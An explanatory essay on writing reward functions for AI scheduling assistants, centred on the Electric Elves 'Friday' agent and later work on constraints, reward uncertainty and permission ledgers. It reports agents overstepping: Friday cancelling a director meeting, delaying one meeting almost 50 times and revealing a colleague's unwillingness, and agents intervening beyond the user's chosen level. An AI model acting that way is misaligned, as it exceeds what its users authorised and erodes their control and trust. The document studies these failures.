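After 50 such meetings, the designer can detect the mistaken probability from the records, because the user was on time for about 15 of them rather than 35. But the designer can't learn from the records that the penalty for a delay should be 2 rather than 4. A designer who sees only the bad decisions may also change the wrong number. Reducing the delay penalty to 1 would make Friday delay this meeting again, since delaying would be worth 8.4. But for another user who does arrive on time 70% of the time, the smaller penalty would make Friday postpone a meeting it should have left alone.

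### One scale for unlike costs

A reward function for a scheduling assistant is hard to write because a Markov decision process adds up its rewards, and an interruption, ten minutes of a colleague's time and a missed meeting have no common unit. The designer has to choose how bad each is relative to the others. Only these ratios matter, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking the user a question and 0.5 for each minute that a group of six people waits. The designer has then made one interruption as bad as keeping the whole group waiting for two minutes, which is 12 minutes of people's time, whether or not anybody in the office would agree.

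Users know a lot that would help the agent, such as which of their meetings can start without them. But Scerri and colleagues think the typical user probably can't express this knowledge as rewards and transition probabilities. The agent could try to learn it from experience, but they warn that this may take an arbitrarily large number of interactions, and that the agent wouldn't benefit from the user's existing knowledge in the meantime. So the designers set the weights themselves.

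Lack of mathematics only partly explains why a reward function is hard to write. If users were asked how long colleagues should wait to spare them one interruption, they would probably say that it depends on who is waiting and what would be interrupted. Even the penalty for rescheduling had to vary about tenfold between meetings.

A user's past choices help only to a limited extent. *PEARL* (2026) deals with assistants that decide which of several overlapping invitations to accept, postpone or decline. It lists learning long-term preferences from past decisions among the requirements for such an assistant, and warns that small mistakes compound and that wrongly modelled preferences lead directly to serious errors in how people spend their time. But a past choice shows only which option the user preferred, not how strongly. If a user once skipped a chat with a student to see the director,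 the director's meeting mattered more, but the user would have made the same choice whether it mattered twice as much or twenty times as much. The assistant needs to know how much more it mattered when weighing a small chance of missing the director against a certain ten-minute delay for six other people.

### How much the weights matter

Scerri and colleagues tested how much Friday's policy depended on the weights they had chosen. They varied one weight at a time, calculated a new policy for each value, and counted how many of the 2,800 states the policy assigned to each action: asking the user, delaying, announcing attendance or announcing absence.

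As the penalty for rescheduling increased, Friday delayed the meeting in fewer states and announced the user's absence in more. The number of states in which it announced attendance jumped when the penalty first rose above zero, then stayed the same. The number in which it asked the user rose and then fell, which the group believed nobody had reported before.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. The user is equally likely to be on time or late. If the user is late and the meeting hasn't moved, the others' waiting costs 6, so leaving the meeting alone costs 3 on average. Asking costs 1 and always brings a correct answer, after which Friday needs to pay for a delay only half the time. The average cost of each option is then:

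| Cost of a delay | Delay without asking | Leave the meeting alone | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Friday should delay a meeting without asking when the penalty for a delay is small, and leave the meeting alone when the penalty is large. Asking the user is best only when the penalty is between 2 and 4, because then neither choice is clearly better. So a designer who raises the penalty to protect the attendees may increase or decrease how often Friday interrupts the user, depending on the penalty's starting value.

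When the group varied the penalty for keeping people waiting, Friday again asked the user most often at intermediate values, though for a slightly different reason. When the penalty is small, Friday's mistakes do little harm, so it decides alone. When the penalty is very large, Friday can't risk a slow reply, so it decides alone even though it decides badly. Raising the penalty also led to more delays, but only when the meeting had already been delayed twice. A third delay is normally penalized too heavily to be worthwhile, but it became worthwhile when keeping people in the meeting room was penalized even more.

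The policy was much less stable when Scerri and colleagues varied the value of the meeting without the user. They explain that this number changes both the value of key actions and the quality of Friday's decisions. In the example of the user who is out of the building, suppose the meeting with the user is still worth 10. If the meeting without the user is worth 7.5, delaying is worth 7.75, so Friday delays. If it is worth 8, delaying is worth 7.8 and telling the others to start is worth 8, so Friday tells them to start, and the same small change can switch the action in every similar state.

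A small error in the weight can abruptly switch the assistant's action without doing much harm, because both actions are worth almost the same near the switching point. A designer who enters 7.5 when the right figure is 8, for example, loses only 0.2. The attendees will notice whether their meeting starts or moves, but if the rest of the reward function is right, they should be nearly as happy either way. Large errors in the weight are more dangerous because the assistant may then choose a much worse action.

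In response to worries about sensitivity, the group says that Friday's actual settings (2 for rescheduling, 1 for waiting and 0.25 for the meeting without the user) lay in flat parts of the graphs. They conclude that small errors should not affect users too greatly, but accept that another application's settings might lie in a steep part.

This reply is fair for small errors, but someone guessing what ten minutes of a colleague's time is worth could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and flat results around 2 are no evidence that 2 was right. The experiments also varied only one weight at a time, so they can't show what happens when two are wrong together. Finally, counting states treats a state that no user ever reaches as equally important as one a user is in every Monday at 2:55.

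The group ran a similar test on a probability by varying the user's average response time together with the penalty for asking. Friday asked in fewer states as replies became slower. Most of the drop came fairly suddenly, at a response time that depended on the penalty, and the number of states was nearly constant before and after it. According to Scerri and colleagues, this happens because the difference in quality between Friday's decision and the user's often falls within a small range, so the growing penalty for waiting exceeds it in many states at about the same point. A wrong estimate of response time can therefore change the policy as abruptly as a wrong weight, but a designer can correct the estimate by timing the user's replies.

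### When every delay has the same penalty

The Friday that put off one meeting almost 50 times was following a learned rule, but an agent that plans ahead can do the same thing if each delay carries the same penalty. Suppose that a five-minute delay costs 0.5 and gives the user a 10% chance of turning up before Friday has to decide again. The meeting is worth 10 with the user and 4 without. If Friday keeps delaying until the user appears, it will need ten delays on average, so this plan is worth

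10 − 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

which is better than starting without the user. After ten delays and no user, the calculation is exactly the same, so Friday delays again. After 48 delays, or four hours, it has run up penalties of 24 for a meeting that was never worth more than 10. But those penalties are in the past, and the next delay still looks worthwhile. Friday will go on like this whenever the penalty for a delay is smaller than the chance that the user appears multiplied by the value the user would add, which here is 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6.

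This example contains an error in the probabilities and another in the reward. If the 10% chance were right, only about one such meeting in 160 would be delayed 48 times. But this happens every time the user has forgotten the meeting, because the model gives someone four hours late the same chance of appearing as someone five minutes late. The reward function also penalizes the 48th delay no more than the first, although the attendees have by then lost an afternoon.

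A penalty that rises with each delay corrects the second error. If the penalty is 0.25 for the first delay, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 for the third, Friday delays twice and then starts the meeting, because 0.75 is more than 0.6. Friday's real reward function had both a rising penalty and an infinite penalty for the fourth delay.

The infinite penalty stops the loop whatever the other weights are, which is useful when nobody is sure of them. But it limits the number of delays, not their total length. Three five-minute delays and three one-hour delays are both within the limit, so the penalty for longer delays still has to be about right. Once Friday has used up its delays, it must choose between starting the meeting, cancelling it and letting people wait, and that choice depends on the same uncertain weights.

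The count of delays also resets with each meeting, because the model handles one meeting at a time. One user had over 250 meetings in seven months. If Friday had delayed each of them three times, the hundreds of delays to earlier meetings would not have raised the penalty for delaying the last one, even though colleagues who met that user every week would have remembered those delays.

### Whose interests count?

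Each Friday acted on behalf of one user, but Scerri and colleagues define its task as maximising the expected utility of the whole team. These aims can conflict. For example, if a user is 15 minutes late for a meeting with five other people, a delay might raise the user's utility by 6 but lower each of the others' by 2. The team's total utility would fall by 4, so Friday should tell the others to start, whereas an assistant that considered only its own user would delay the meeting.

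The formula also leaves out what the user gets from attending. A new student who sits silently through a large research meeting may need it more than anyone else there but contributes almost nothing to it, so Friday would readily tell the others to start without that student.

Serving only the user would hardly be better, because if all six people had assistants that delayed the meeting whenever it suited their own user, it might never start. A reward function that counts the inconvenience to everyone prevents this, but the assistant will then sometimes act against its own user, for reasons the user may not see and using weights the user didn't choose.

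Even when every agent takes the team into account, a series of reasonable decisions can add up to a bad result. Scerri and colleagues give the example of the presenter auctions, where responsible agents might assign the same person week after week. The best bid may well come from the person who presented last time, and a reward based on bid quality has no penalty for choosing that person again. In the seven auctions they list, Scerri presented in the first two and Tambe in two of the last three, although nine people could bid. Seven auctions are too few to show unfairness, and the human team leader made the first choice. But the risk of repeatedly choosing the same person explains why the group wanted to give the leader a chance to decide.

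### Putting numbers on colleagues

After the assistant Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, one obvious remedy was to increase the penalty for such cancellations. The reward function would then have to penalize letting down the director more than letting down a student. Most people have some such ranking in mind, but few would want it recorded under their name.

Ratings of people's importance leaked in Electric Elves. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms among the project's important lessons.

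Better security would only partly keep the weights secret, because the assistant's actions reveal them. If a student's meetings move whenever the professor is busy and the director's never do, the student can work out the ranking without seeing the weights. Secrecy also hides the weights from the people best placed to say that they are wrong, and it prevents the assistant from honestly explaining why it moved someone's meeting.

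A user who expects colleagues to see the ratings may politely rate everyone as about equally important. Friday would then treat the director's meeting like any other and could repeat the original mistake.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Friday posted its user's location on a web page. Group members often checked the page because it saved them from tracking each other down, but Scerri and colleagues report that users felt they had less privacy. The security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch was also a concern.

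The delay MDP's reward function had no term for either. A term for privacy would not have helped much, because a reward function can influence only the actions the policy chooses between, and posting the user's location was not one of them. The posting happened all the time, whatever Friday decided about the meeting.

Privacy mattered even more outside the research group. The office version of Electric Elves needed detailed information about people's calendars. The team considered deploying it at DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, but deploying it there raised problems with privacy and access to internal services. The team turned instead to a travel assistant, which could run entirely outside the organisation.

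The agents could also be too frank. Group members had a tool for watching the presenter auctions as they went on, and in one auction it showed everyone that a colleague was capable of giving the presentation but unwilling to do it. People usually put this more gently. Someone who would rather not present has a busy week, and someone who would rather not meet a colleague is unfortunately tied up. Evasions like these spare people's feelings at little cost. But Friday's reward function encouraged it to keep the team informed, and it had no term for tact. (Adding one would create a new problem, since the other agents would be making plans based on excuses.)

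Users also gamed the auctions, which was possible because the auctioneer relied on their bids without checking whether they were true. A user who always bid "unwilling" could avoid presenting, leaving colleagues who bid honestly to present more often. In an ordinary conversation, someone might have pointed out that it was that user's turn.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, lists the project under the title "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms". The designers wrote a reward function about meetings, but the agents' behaviour also affected other things that people in an office care about.

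Designers can add a term for each such problem they know about, but every new term needs a weight, and they can't add terms for problems they haven't thought of. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, observe that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees that may go beyond the agent's initial conception of optimal behaviour. That is, users may want to rule out an action even when the agent calculates that it is best.

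### Users who adapt to the assistant

Friday was supposed to save people's time, but some users arrived early so that it wouldn't delay their meetings. Under the reward function, this is pure improvement because nobody has to wait for these users, even though they have to wait for everyone else. A user who arrived two minutes early for 250 meetings would spend more than eight hours waiting.

When users adapt, the probabilities change as well. In the example of the user outside the building, Friday should delay the meeting if the chance of arrival by 3:00 is below 60%. Suppose the user gets tired of the delays and sets off earlier, which raises this chance from 30% to 70%. After enough punctual arrivals, Friday stops delaying. The user then has no reason to hurry, the chance falls back to 30%, and some weeks later the delays begin again. Nobody changed the reward function during this cycle,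 and each of Friday's estimates fairly summarized what the user had been doing.

A designer could avoid this cycle by never updating the estimates, but then they would go out of date whenever users changed their habits for other reasons. Updating them also has a drawback, because users found it unsettling when a learned model changed what their agent did. Someone who knows that Friday waits until five minutes after a meeting's start before delaying it can plan around that. If Friday begins to delay meetings at the start instead, the new policy may be better on average and still surprise a user who relied on the old one.

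Users therefore value predictability, but Friday's formula has no term for it. *PEARL* lists adapting to changing preferences as a requirement for a reliable calendar assistant, which seems right, since an assistant that never adapts will eventually be wrong about almost everyone. But if the assistant adapts to its user's habits while the user is adapting to it, its behavior may never stabilize, and a reward function written for one meeting doesn't reward stability.

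### When the user's answer is wrong

Friday's model treats any answer from the user as correct, but users can be wrong, for example about when they will arrive. Schurr and colleagues raised the same objection for disaster response.

In the first example of the 3:00 meeting, an answer was worth 10 and delaying without asking was worth 5. With a 60% chance of an answer, asking was worth 7. Now suppose that a wrong answer leaves everyone waiting for someone who doesn't come, and is worth −1. If 70% of the user's answers are right, the average answer is worth

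0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7

and asking is worth −1 + 0.6 × 6.7 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.02. That is almost exactly what Friday would get by delaying the meeting without bothering the user. If the user is any less reliable, Friday should stop asking, but an agent that still values every answer at 10 will go on interrupting the user for information that isn't worth the interruption.

Friday's formula treats the value of an answer as a reward, even though that value combines how often users are right with how much harm they do when they are wrong. A designer could check how often users are right by comparing when they said they would arrive with when they did.

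A user's answer can also be accurate but wrong for the team. A user who asks for another 15 minutes and arrives exactly 15 minutes later may have kept the other attendees waiting for a contribution that none of them needed. The answer would be correct according to arrival records. Somebody would have to decide what the other attendees' 15 minutes were worth before calling it a mistake.

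## Can user-set limits and questions make up for an unreliable reward function?

A user may know that they never want a meeting moved to lunchtime, even if they can't say how many minutes of a colleague's time an interruption is worth. Electric Elves let its users enter such rules directly as constraints, which forbid or require certain states or actions regardless of the reward function.

### From a wish to a constraint

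Users entered their constraints in a form that picked out states by their features. "Never move a meeting to noon" became a forbidden-state constraint on every state with a meeting time of 12 pm, which ruled out any delay that would lead to one. "Always ask me when I am in my office" became a forbidden-action constraint. In states where the user was in the office at the time of the meeting, it forbade every action except asking.

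Scerri and colleagues define four kinds of constraint by what a policy must guarantee:

| Constraint | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever reaching the state and taking the action there is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching the state and taking the action there is 1 |

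Friday applied these rules literally. The noon constraint also matches a lunch meeting that the user deliberately arranged for noon. To allow that meeting, the user would have to add a condition that the meeting's original time was not noon. The form allowed this because it accepted several features at once.

The office constraint has a more serious side effect. It forbids waiting and delaying as well as deciding, so if the user doesn't answer, Friday can only ask again. Users who chose it knew they always made the decision when at their desks. But with an average reply time of five minutes, about 5% of questions would still be unanswered after 15 minutes, and the other attendees would be left waiting, as they were under Friday's earliest version. The constraint also fails to apply if Friday wrongly infers from a lack of keyboard activity that the user is out.

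### How a prohibition spreads backwards

Suppose a user is missing from a meeting, and Friday can delay it by 15 minutes, start it without the user, or cancel it. The user has forbidden noon meetings, cancellations, and starting a meeting without the user once it has been moved.

Suppose a meeting due at 11:30 has moved to 11:45, and the user is still missing. Another delay would move it to noon, which is forbidden, and so are both other actions. Because every action breaks a constraint, this state becomes forbidden too, although the user never mentioned 11:45. Friday then can't delay at 11:30 either, because a delay might lead to the forbidden state, so it can only start the meeting without the user.

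"Might" covers any probability above zero. Suppose the user has a 95% chance of arriving by 11:45, the meeting is worth 10 with them and 4 without, and a delay costs 2. If Friday could delay the meeting, then start without the user in the remaining 5% of cases, the delay would be worth −2 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 7.7. Starting without the user at 11:30 is worth 4. The group therefore loses 3.7 to avoid a 5% chance of breaking a constraint that the user may not have considered very important.

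To find a policy that respects the constraints, Scerri and colleagues modified value iteration so that each state has three entries: whether a forbidding constraint might be broken from that state on, which requirements are certain to be met, and the expected reward. The algorithm compares actions on these entries in that order, so the reward only breaks ties. It can therefore first remove the states and actions that the constraints rule out, then run ordinary value iteration on the rest. The extra work in each step grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

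The resulting policy provably satisfies all the constraints whenever some policy can. The proof assumes that the model's transition probabilities are correct. This assumption is safe for the noon constraint, because a delay moves the scheduled time by a known amount, but less safe for a constraint that depends on how users move around.

### Ten constraints from a whole office

Scerri and colleagues merged all the Electric Elves users' constraints into a set of ten distinct ones and added these one at a time to the delay MDP. They repeated this with the constraints in five different orders, and on three larger versions of the model with finer time steps.

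| | No constraints | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| States in the original model | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Average number of permitted actions per state | 3.289 | 2.476 |

Planning time fell by 28% on the original model and by 53% on the largest, which had 4,400 states. Checking the constraints took some time, but value iteration saved much more because it had fewer states and actions to consider.

Even with the constraints, the choice of policy still depended almost entirely on the reward function. If every state had the average number of actions, the original model would allow 3.289 to the power of 2,760 policies, a number with more than 1,400 digits. According to Scerri and colleagues, the ten constraints halved the logarithm of the number of policies, which still leaves a number with hundreds of digits. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so a Friday in actual use would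 have had even more policies to choose from.

This test measured the size of the problem and the time needed to solve it, but not how often a constraint changed what Friday did or whether users were happier with the result.

### Why not use a large penalty?

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If moving a meeting to noon carries a penalty of 20, Friday will still move it when that is the only way to save a meeting worth 30. The designer also has to guess the 20, which is as hard as guessing any other weight. By contrast, Friday will avoid a forbidden state even if all the weights are wrong.

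*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* makes this case for constraints on safety grounds. It replies to *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, in which Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up Isaac Asimov's principle that a robot must put protecting people from harm above obeying their orders. They asked how to define "harm", how an agent can avoid it without an unmanageable amount of computation, and what the agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals. With user constraints, the propagation algorithm keeps the computation manageable, and the constraints always take priority over the reward. A general definition of harm is largely unnecessary because each user decides what to forbid.

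The constraints protect only what the user thought of protecting. Milind Tambe could have forbidden his assistant, Friday, to cancel meetings with the division director, but only if he had foreseen that mistake. The user's orders also take priority over everything else, including the interests of the other attendees, whereas Asimov's laws put protection from harm above obedience to orders.

Suppose a user forbids Friday to cancel a meeting, start it without them or leave people waiting, so that it can only delay the meeting. Because constraints take priority over rewards, Friday would delay a fourth time despite the infinite penalty for doing so, unless the designers had also made that limit a constraint. The user's constraints would then have recreated the problem of the meeting that was moved almost 50 times.

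Constraints can also conflict. One might forbid meetings at noon while another requires a meeting to take place on its planned day, when noon is the only time left. By default, the algorithm follows the prohibition and drops the requirement. A designer can reverse that order, and in either case the agent can detect the conflict and tell the user.

Two conflicting prohibitions are harder to handle, because the algorithm records whether some prohibition might be broken but not which one or how likely a breach is. If every available action has at least a 1% chance of breaking a prohibition, the algorithm treats an action that is certain to break three as no worse than the others. It is therefore important to warn the user when a breach has become unavoidable, since the policy may then be a poor guide.

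### Planning with the average reward

When the user's limits allow several actions, the assistant still needs rewards to choose between them. It can treat those rewards as uncertain, as it does the user's location or goal.

Take the earlier meeting at 3:00 whose user is out of the building, and suppose the assistant thinks that the penalty for a delay is equally likely to be 2 or 4:

| Action | Delay costs 2 | Delay costs 4 | Average |
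|---|---|---|---|
| Delay by 15 minutes | 7.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Announce that the user will attend | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The assistant should delay the meeting. It would reach the same answer if it set the penalty to 3, the average of 2 and 4, and planned as usual.

This works for any Markov decision process with a known set of possible reward functions, as Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, show. If reward function Rᵢ has probability ψᵢ, the average reward function is

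R̄(s, a) = Σ ψᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a)

A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by the probabilities of reaching each state. Those probabilities don't depend on which reward function is correct, so a policy's value under the average reward function, R̄, equals its average value across the possible reward functions. The policy that is best for R̄ is therefore the best on average, and finding it is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, add that this holds even when the uncertain rewards are correlated, for instance when users who dislike delays also tend to dislike interruptions.

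The result requires all the reward functions to use the same scale. If one of them were multiplied by ten, it would count ten times as much in the average. The assistant must also be indifferent to risk, because a good average can include a bad result under one of the reward functions. Most importantly, the assistant must have no way of learning more, because an assistant that can ask the user may do better than one that relies on the average alone.

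### What is an answer worth?

If the assistant could find out the true penalty before acting, it would delay the meeting when the penalty was 2, for a value of 7.4, and announce attendance when it was 4, for a value of 5.9. The average is 6.65, compared with 6.4 without asking. The answer is worth the difference, 0.25. In general,

value of a question = Σ Pr(answer) × (value of the best policy after that answer) − value of the best policy now

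The assistant should ask a question if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. This benefit is never negative, since the assistant could ignore the answer, and it is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same policy.

A question can be worth more when the assistant is less uncertain. Here the answer is worth most, 0.375, when there is a 75% chance that the penalty is 4, because both actions are then equally good on average. If the chance is 95%, the answer is worth only 0.075, because it will almost certainly confirm what the assistant was going to do.

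If asking the user a question lowers the reward by 1, as in the earlier examples, a question that adds only 0.25 isn't worth asking for a single meeting. But the answer also applies to later meetings of the same kind, so the gains offset the penalty after four meetings. Asking whether the user will be on time today helps only today, so the benefit today must be at least 1.

### What to do while waiting for the answer

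The user may take a while to reply, and the assistant can make the answer useless by acting too soon. If it follows the average rewards and delays the 3:00 meeting right away, it can no longer use a reply showing that delays are worse than it thought.

Cohn and colleagues therefore plan the question together with the behaviour that follows it. The value of a combined plan is

− cost of asking + expected reward until the answer arrives + expected value from then on

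Suppose the question in the example is about a preference that affects many meetings, so the burden of asking is negligible for each one. Waiting for the answer gives attendees later notice. If that lowers the plan's value by 0.1, asking and waiting is worth 6.65 − 0.1 = 6.55, which is better than the 6.4 from delaying the meeting now. If late notice lowers the value by 0.3, the plan is worth only 6.35, and the assistant should delay the meeting at once. It can still ask, but the answer will help only with future meetings.

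Cohn and colleagues' algorithm finds the best behaviour to go with each possible question, then picks the best question-behaviour pair. It plans as though this were the last question it would ask, and repeats the calculation when an answer arrives. To save time, it groups answers that lead to similar average rewards. If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every action, their best achievable values differ by at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the values differ by at most 1.

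The experiments used a simulated machine-configuration task, and the method assumes every answer is truthful. It allows for slow replies, as a scheduling assistant must, but it assigns each question a fixed penalty and doesn't model how well the user can answer at a particular moment.

### Asking when the user can tell

Perrault and Boutilier study that second problem. Their assistant controls a home's heating and cooling, and people find it hard to say how much they value a given temperature unless they are feeling it or felt it recently. In their model, called experiential elicitation, how much a question burdens the user and how much error the answer contains both depend on the present state and what the user has experienced so far.

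Past behaviour can't replace such questions entirely. Perrault and Boutilier point out that a sleeping user can't use cheap electricity at night, so the user's past behaviour doesn't show whether they would want an agent to use it. Similarly, someone who never moved meetings because each move took a dozen emails may be glad to have an assistant move them.

A question can be much more valuable when the user has just experienced what it asks about. In the meeting example, suppose that a user asked about the penalty for a delay gives the right answer 80% of the time when asked out of the blue and 95% of the time just after sitting through a delayed meeting. The answer then adds 0.05 to the reward per meeting in the first case and 0.20 in the second. If asking the question reduces the total reward by 1, the answer takes 20 meetings to make up for that loss in the first case and five in the second.

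The assistant may therefore have to bring about a situation before it can ask a useful question about it. Perrault and Boutilier use an artificial example to show that failing to do this can be arbitrarily bad. Say there are 100 possible settings, and the user gets a reward of 1 per step from one of them and nothing from the others. The assistant can't observe the user's enjoyment, so it won't notice when it has found the right setting. It can identify that setting with a single question, but only from a special state that carries a penalty of 5 to enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, an assistant that enters that state and asks can expect a total discounted reward of about 93, compared with 1 if it never asks.

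To test how much people mind a schedule change, an assistant has to move a real meeting, and most of the people affected didn't agree to take part. A thermostat that tries out a setting only leaves the household slightly too warm for an hour. The assistant can avoid such tests by waiting until a meeting is delayed for some other reason and asking afterwards how much people minded.

Perrault and Boutilier use relative value queries, which ask how much better one state is than another. One of their examples asks what saving on electricity would make an extra degree acceptable for an hour. A scheduling assistant could ask how long six colleagues would have to wait before the user would rather be interrupted. From the answer, the assistant can work out how much the user minds an interruption relative to keeping the colleagues waiting, which it can't learn from the user's past choices.

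In simulations on a mixture of real and artificial data, their method earned more reward than several simpler methods. They assume that the user can answer any reasonable number of questions before the situation changes, so their model leaves out the slow replies that Cohn and colleagues include.

### Advice instead of action

An assistant that doesn't know the rewards can also advise the user instead of acting. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) consider a person facing a new problem who knows what they want but can't describe it as a reward function. At each step, the assistant suggests an action ("have you considered doing this?") and learns from what the person does next.

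A rejected suggestion is hard to interpret because people also make mistakes. De Peuter and Kaski model a user who first picks an action and then compares it with the suggestion. The chance of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of the suggestion − value of the user's own choice)))

Both values are as the user sees them, and a larger β means that the user picks the better option more reliably. For example, with β = 1, the assistant suggests delaying a 3:00 meeting by 15 minutes, and two users both intend to say that they will be there at 3:00. The first dislikes delays more, with a penalty of 4. The second has a penalty of 2 but believes the journey has a 70% chance of ending by 3:00, when the true chance is 30%.

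| User | Value of delaying, as the user sees it | Value of announcing attendance, as the user sees it | Chance of accepting the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes delays | 5.4 | 5.9 | 38% |
| Optimistic about the journey | 7.4 | 7.9 | 38% |

Although the two users respond identically to this suggestion, the assistant should leave the first user's meeting alone and show the second a realistic travel time. It could not learn which user it had by repeating the suggestion in the same situation. But if both users knew they would arrive at 3:15, the first would accept a delay 73% of the time and the second 95%, so advice given then would help to tell them apart. De Peuter and Kaski's planner accounts for this by valuing a suggestion partly for what the response will reveal.

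In simulations of two problems, planning a day trip and managing an inventory with uncertain demand, an assistant that gave advice earned significantly more reward for the simulated user than assistants that first tried to learn the reward function and then took over. Allowing for the user's biases improved the results further. A hybrid that could both advise and act did better than advice alone, but the user gave up some control and, with it, some protection against bad actions.

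That protection depends on the user being there to reject the advice. A day-trip planner has the traveller's attention because the traveller makes every decision. Friday often had to decide while its user was away, when advice would go unanswered just as a question would. The simulated users in the experiments also behave in the way the planner expects, so the results don't show how well it would cope with real people's mistakes.

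### Permission as a separate record

Two papers from September 2026 deal with proactive agents, which start work without being explicitly asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as a constrained POMDP. The agent has a belief about what the user wants and whether they can be interrupted. A ledger, separate from this belief, lists which actions the user has authorised, what they apply to, their purpose and when the authorisation expires.

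Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter the ledger. If a user has accepted ten delays in a row, the agent may be 99% sure that they would accept an eleventh, but it still has no permission to make one by itself. Friday's user constraints, by contrast, allowed anything the user hadn't forbidden. With a ledger, if the user overlooks something, the agent asks a needless question instead of taking an unwanted action.

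If the ledger of user-set limits has no entry for late arrivals, the assistant would have to ask the user what to do and wait for an answer while six people sat in a meeting room waiting for the user. A sensible entry would also have to cover what happens if the user doesn't reply. For example, it could allow the assistant to delay an internal meeting once, by 15 minutes, if the user hasn't replied within five minutes.

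Tang and colleagues call the constrained POMDP an "analytical language" and don't assume that existing systems solve it. Their reward function has separate weights for interruptions and questions, so someone still has to choose them for the actions that the ledger permits.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when an agent goes further than its user wants. It distinguishes three levels of intervention: preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, and acting without confirmation. A user may choose different levels for different tasks. A software developer, for instance, might let an agent edit test code freely but ask to approve every change to the application itself.

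In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong level, even when the agent had done the task correctly. Returning to the right level did not necessarily restore trust. Participants were more forgiving of poor quality. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help when the agent worked while they were inactive, even if they had to correct the result.

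Oh and colleagues also built a simulated test with ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, and used it to evaluate 23 combinations of language models and supporting software. Agents that did the work well were only slightly more likely to intervene at the right level (a correlation of 0.34). Language models used to judge trust gave scores that depended mostly on how well the agent had done the task and changed little when it had overstepped. A developer relying on these judges could therefore miss the loss of trust that the human participants reported.

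The test and the study provide real measurements, but the design principles built around them are still a proposed framework. Oh and colleagues combine task performance, timing and trust in a weighted sum, but they have no experiment to show what the weights should be. Thirty people's reactions to scenarios can't determine those weights or show how trust develops over months with an assistant that manages a real calendar.

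A reward function written for one meeting may undervalue permission because it leaves out how the user responds afterward. Suppose an unapproved delay is worth 7.4 and the permitted action is worth 5.9, so overstepping gains 1.5 in that meeting. If the user then insists on approving every change, and slow approvals reduce the reward by 0.5 per meeting, the gain is gone after three meetings.

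## Can an assistant learn scheduling decisions from rewards in training?

Friday and later planners computed their policies from a model that someone had written. A developer can also train a language model to make the decisions. The language model reads a description of the situation, such as calendar entries and recent messages, and picks an action. The developer's software scores that action, then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, doesn't need a table of transition probabilities.

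In the earlier decision at 2:55, an answer from the user was worth 10, a delay without asking was worth 5, and asking subtracted 1. Each time the language model asks, it scores 9 if the user answers and 4 if the user doesn't and the meeting is delayed. If users answer 60% of the time, those scores average 7, which is what the planner calculated. Nobody has to specify the 60% for training, because it determines how often each score occurs, but someone still has to choose the values 10, 5 and 1.

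Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the language model respond to the same situation several times and compares each response's score with the group's average. Suppose the model asks the user in two responses, scoring 9 and 4 by chance, and delays in the other two, scoring 5 each time. The average is 5.75, so training makes the question that scored 9 more likely and the other three responses less likely, including the other question. The advantage of asking shows only over many such groups. An assistant can't collect that many outcomes from real meetings without annoying a lot of people, so developers use recorded or simulated ones.

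The main advantage of a language model is that it can read a meeting's title, its attendees and the organisation chart without anyone converting them into a few thousand numbered states. The drawback is that developers must specify the desired behaviour entirely through the training reward. Friday's designers could change one weight and compute a new policy almost at once, whereas a developer who finds a mistake in a training reward has to train the model again. A trained language model also has no list of states from which to remove those a user has forbidden, so a separate program has to block actions that lead to them.

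### A year of clashing invitations

*PEARL*, published in January 2026, trains a language model to choose between overlapping invitations. Its test, CalConflictBench, takes the agent through a simulated year. In each round, the agent sees several events that clash, the user's calendar, an organisation chart, and what the user chose in up to 20 earlier rounds. It must accept exactly one event and reject the rest. It also ranks the events and gives a reason. The test covers ten invented users in two invented organisations, with 104 decisions for each user. (The description of the test mentions one decision a week, but 104 in a year makes two.)

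To decide which choice is correct, the researchers wrote a set of rules for each role, based on anonymised calendars and interviews with researchers, executives and engineers. The rules, which the agent never sees, include weighted priorities such as meeting deadlines or looking after staff.

A program then fills each user's year with regular meetings and marks some as accepted and others as declined. For an accepted meeting, it adds competing events that the role's priorities rank lower. For a declined one, it adds one event that should win and several that shouldn't. Two annotators check each case independently, and a third settles their disagreements. The correct choice is therefore what someone in that role should do under the rules, which may differ from what any particular person would do.

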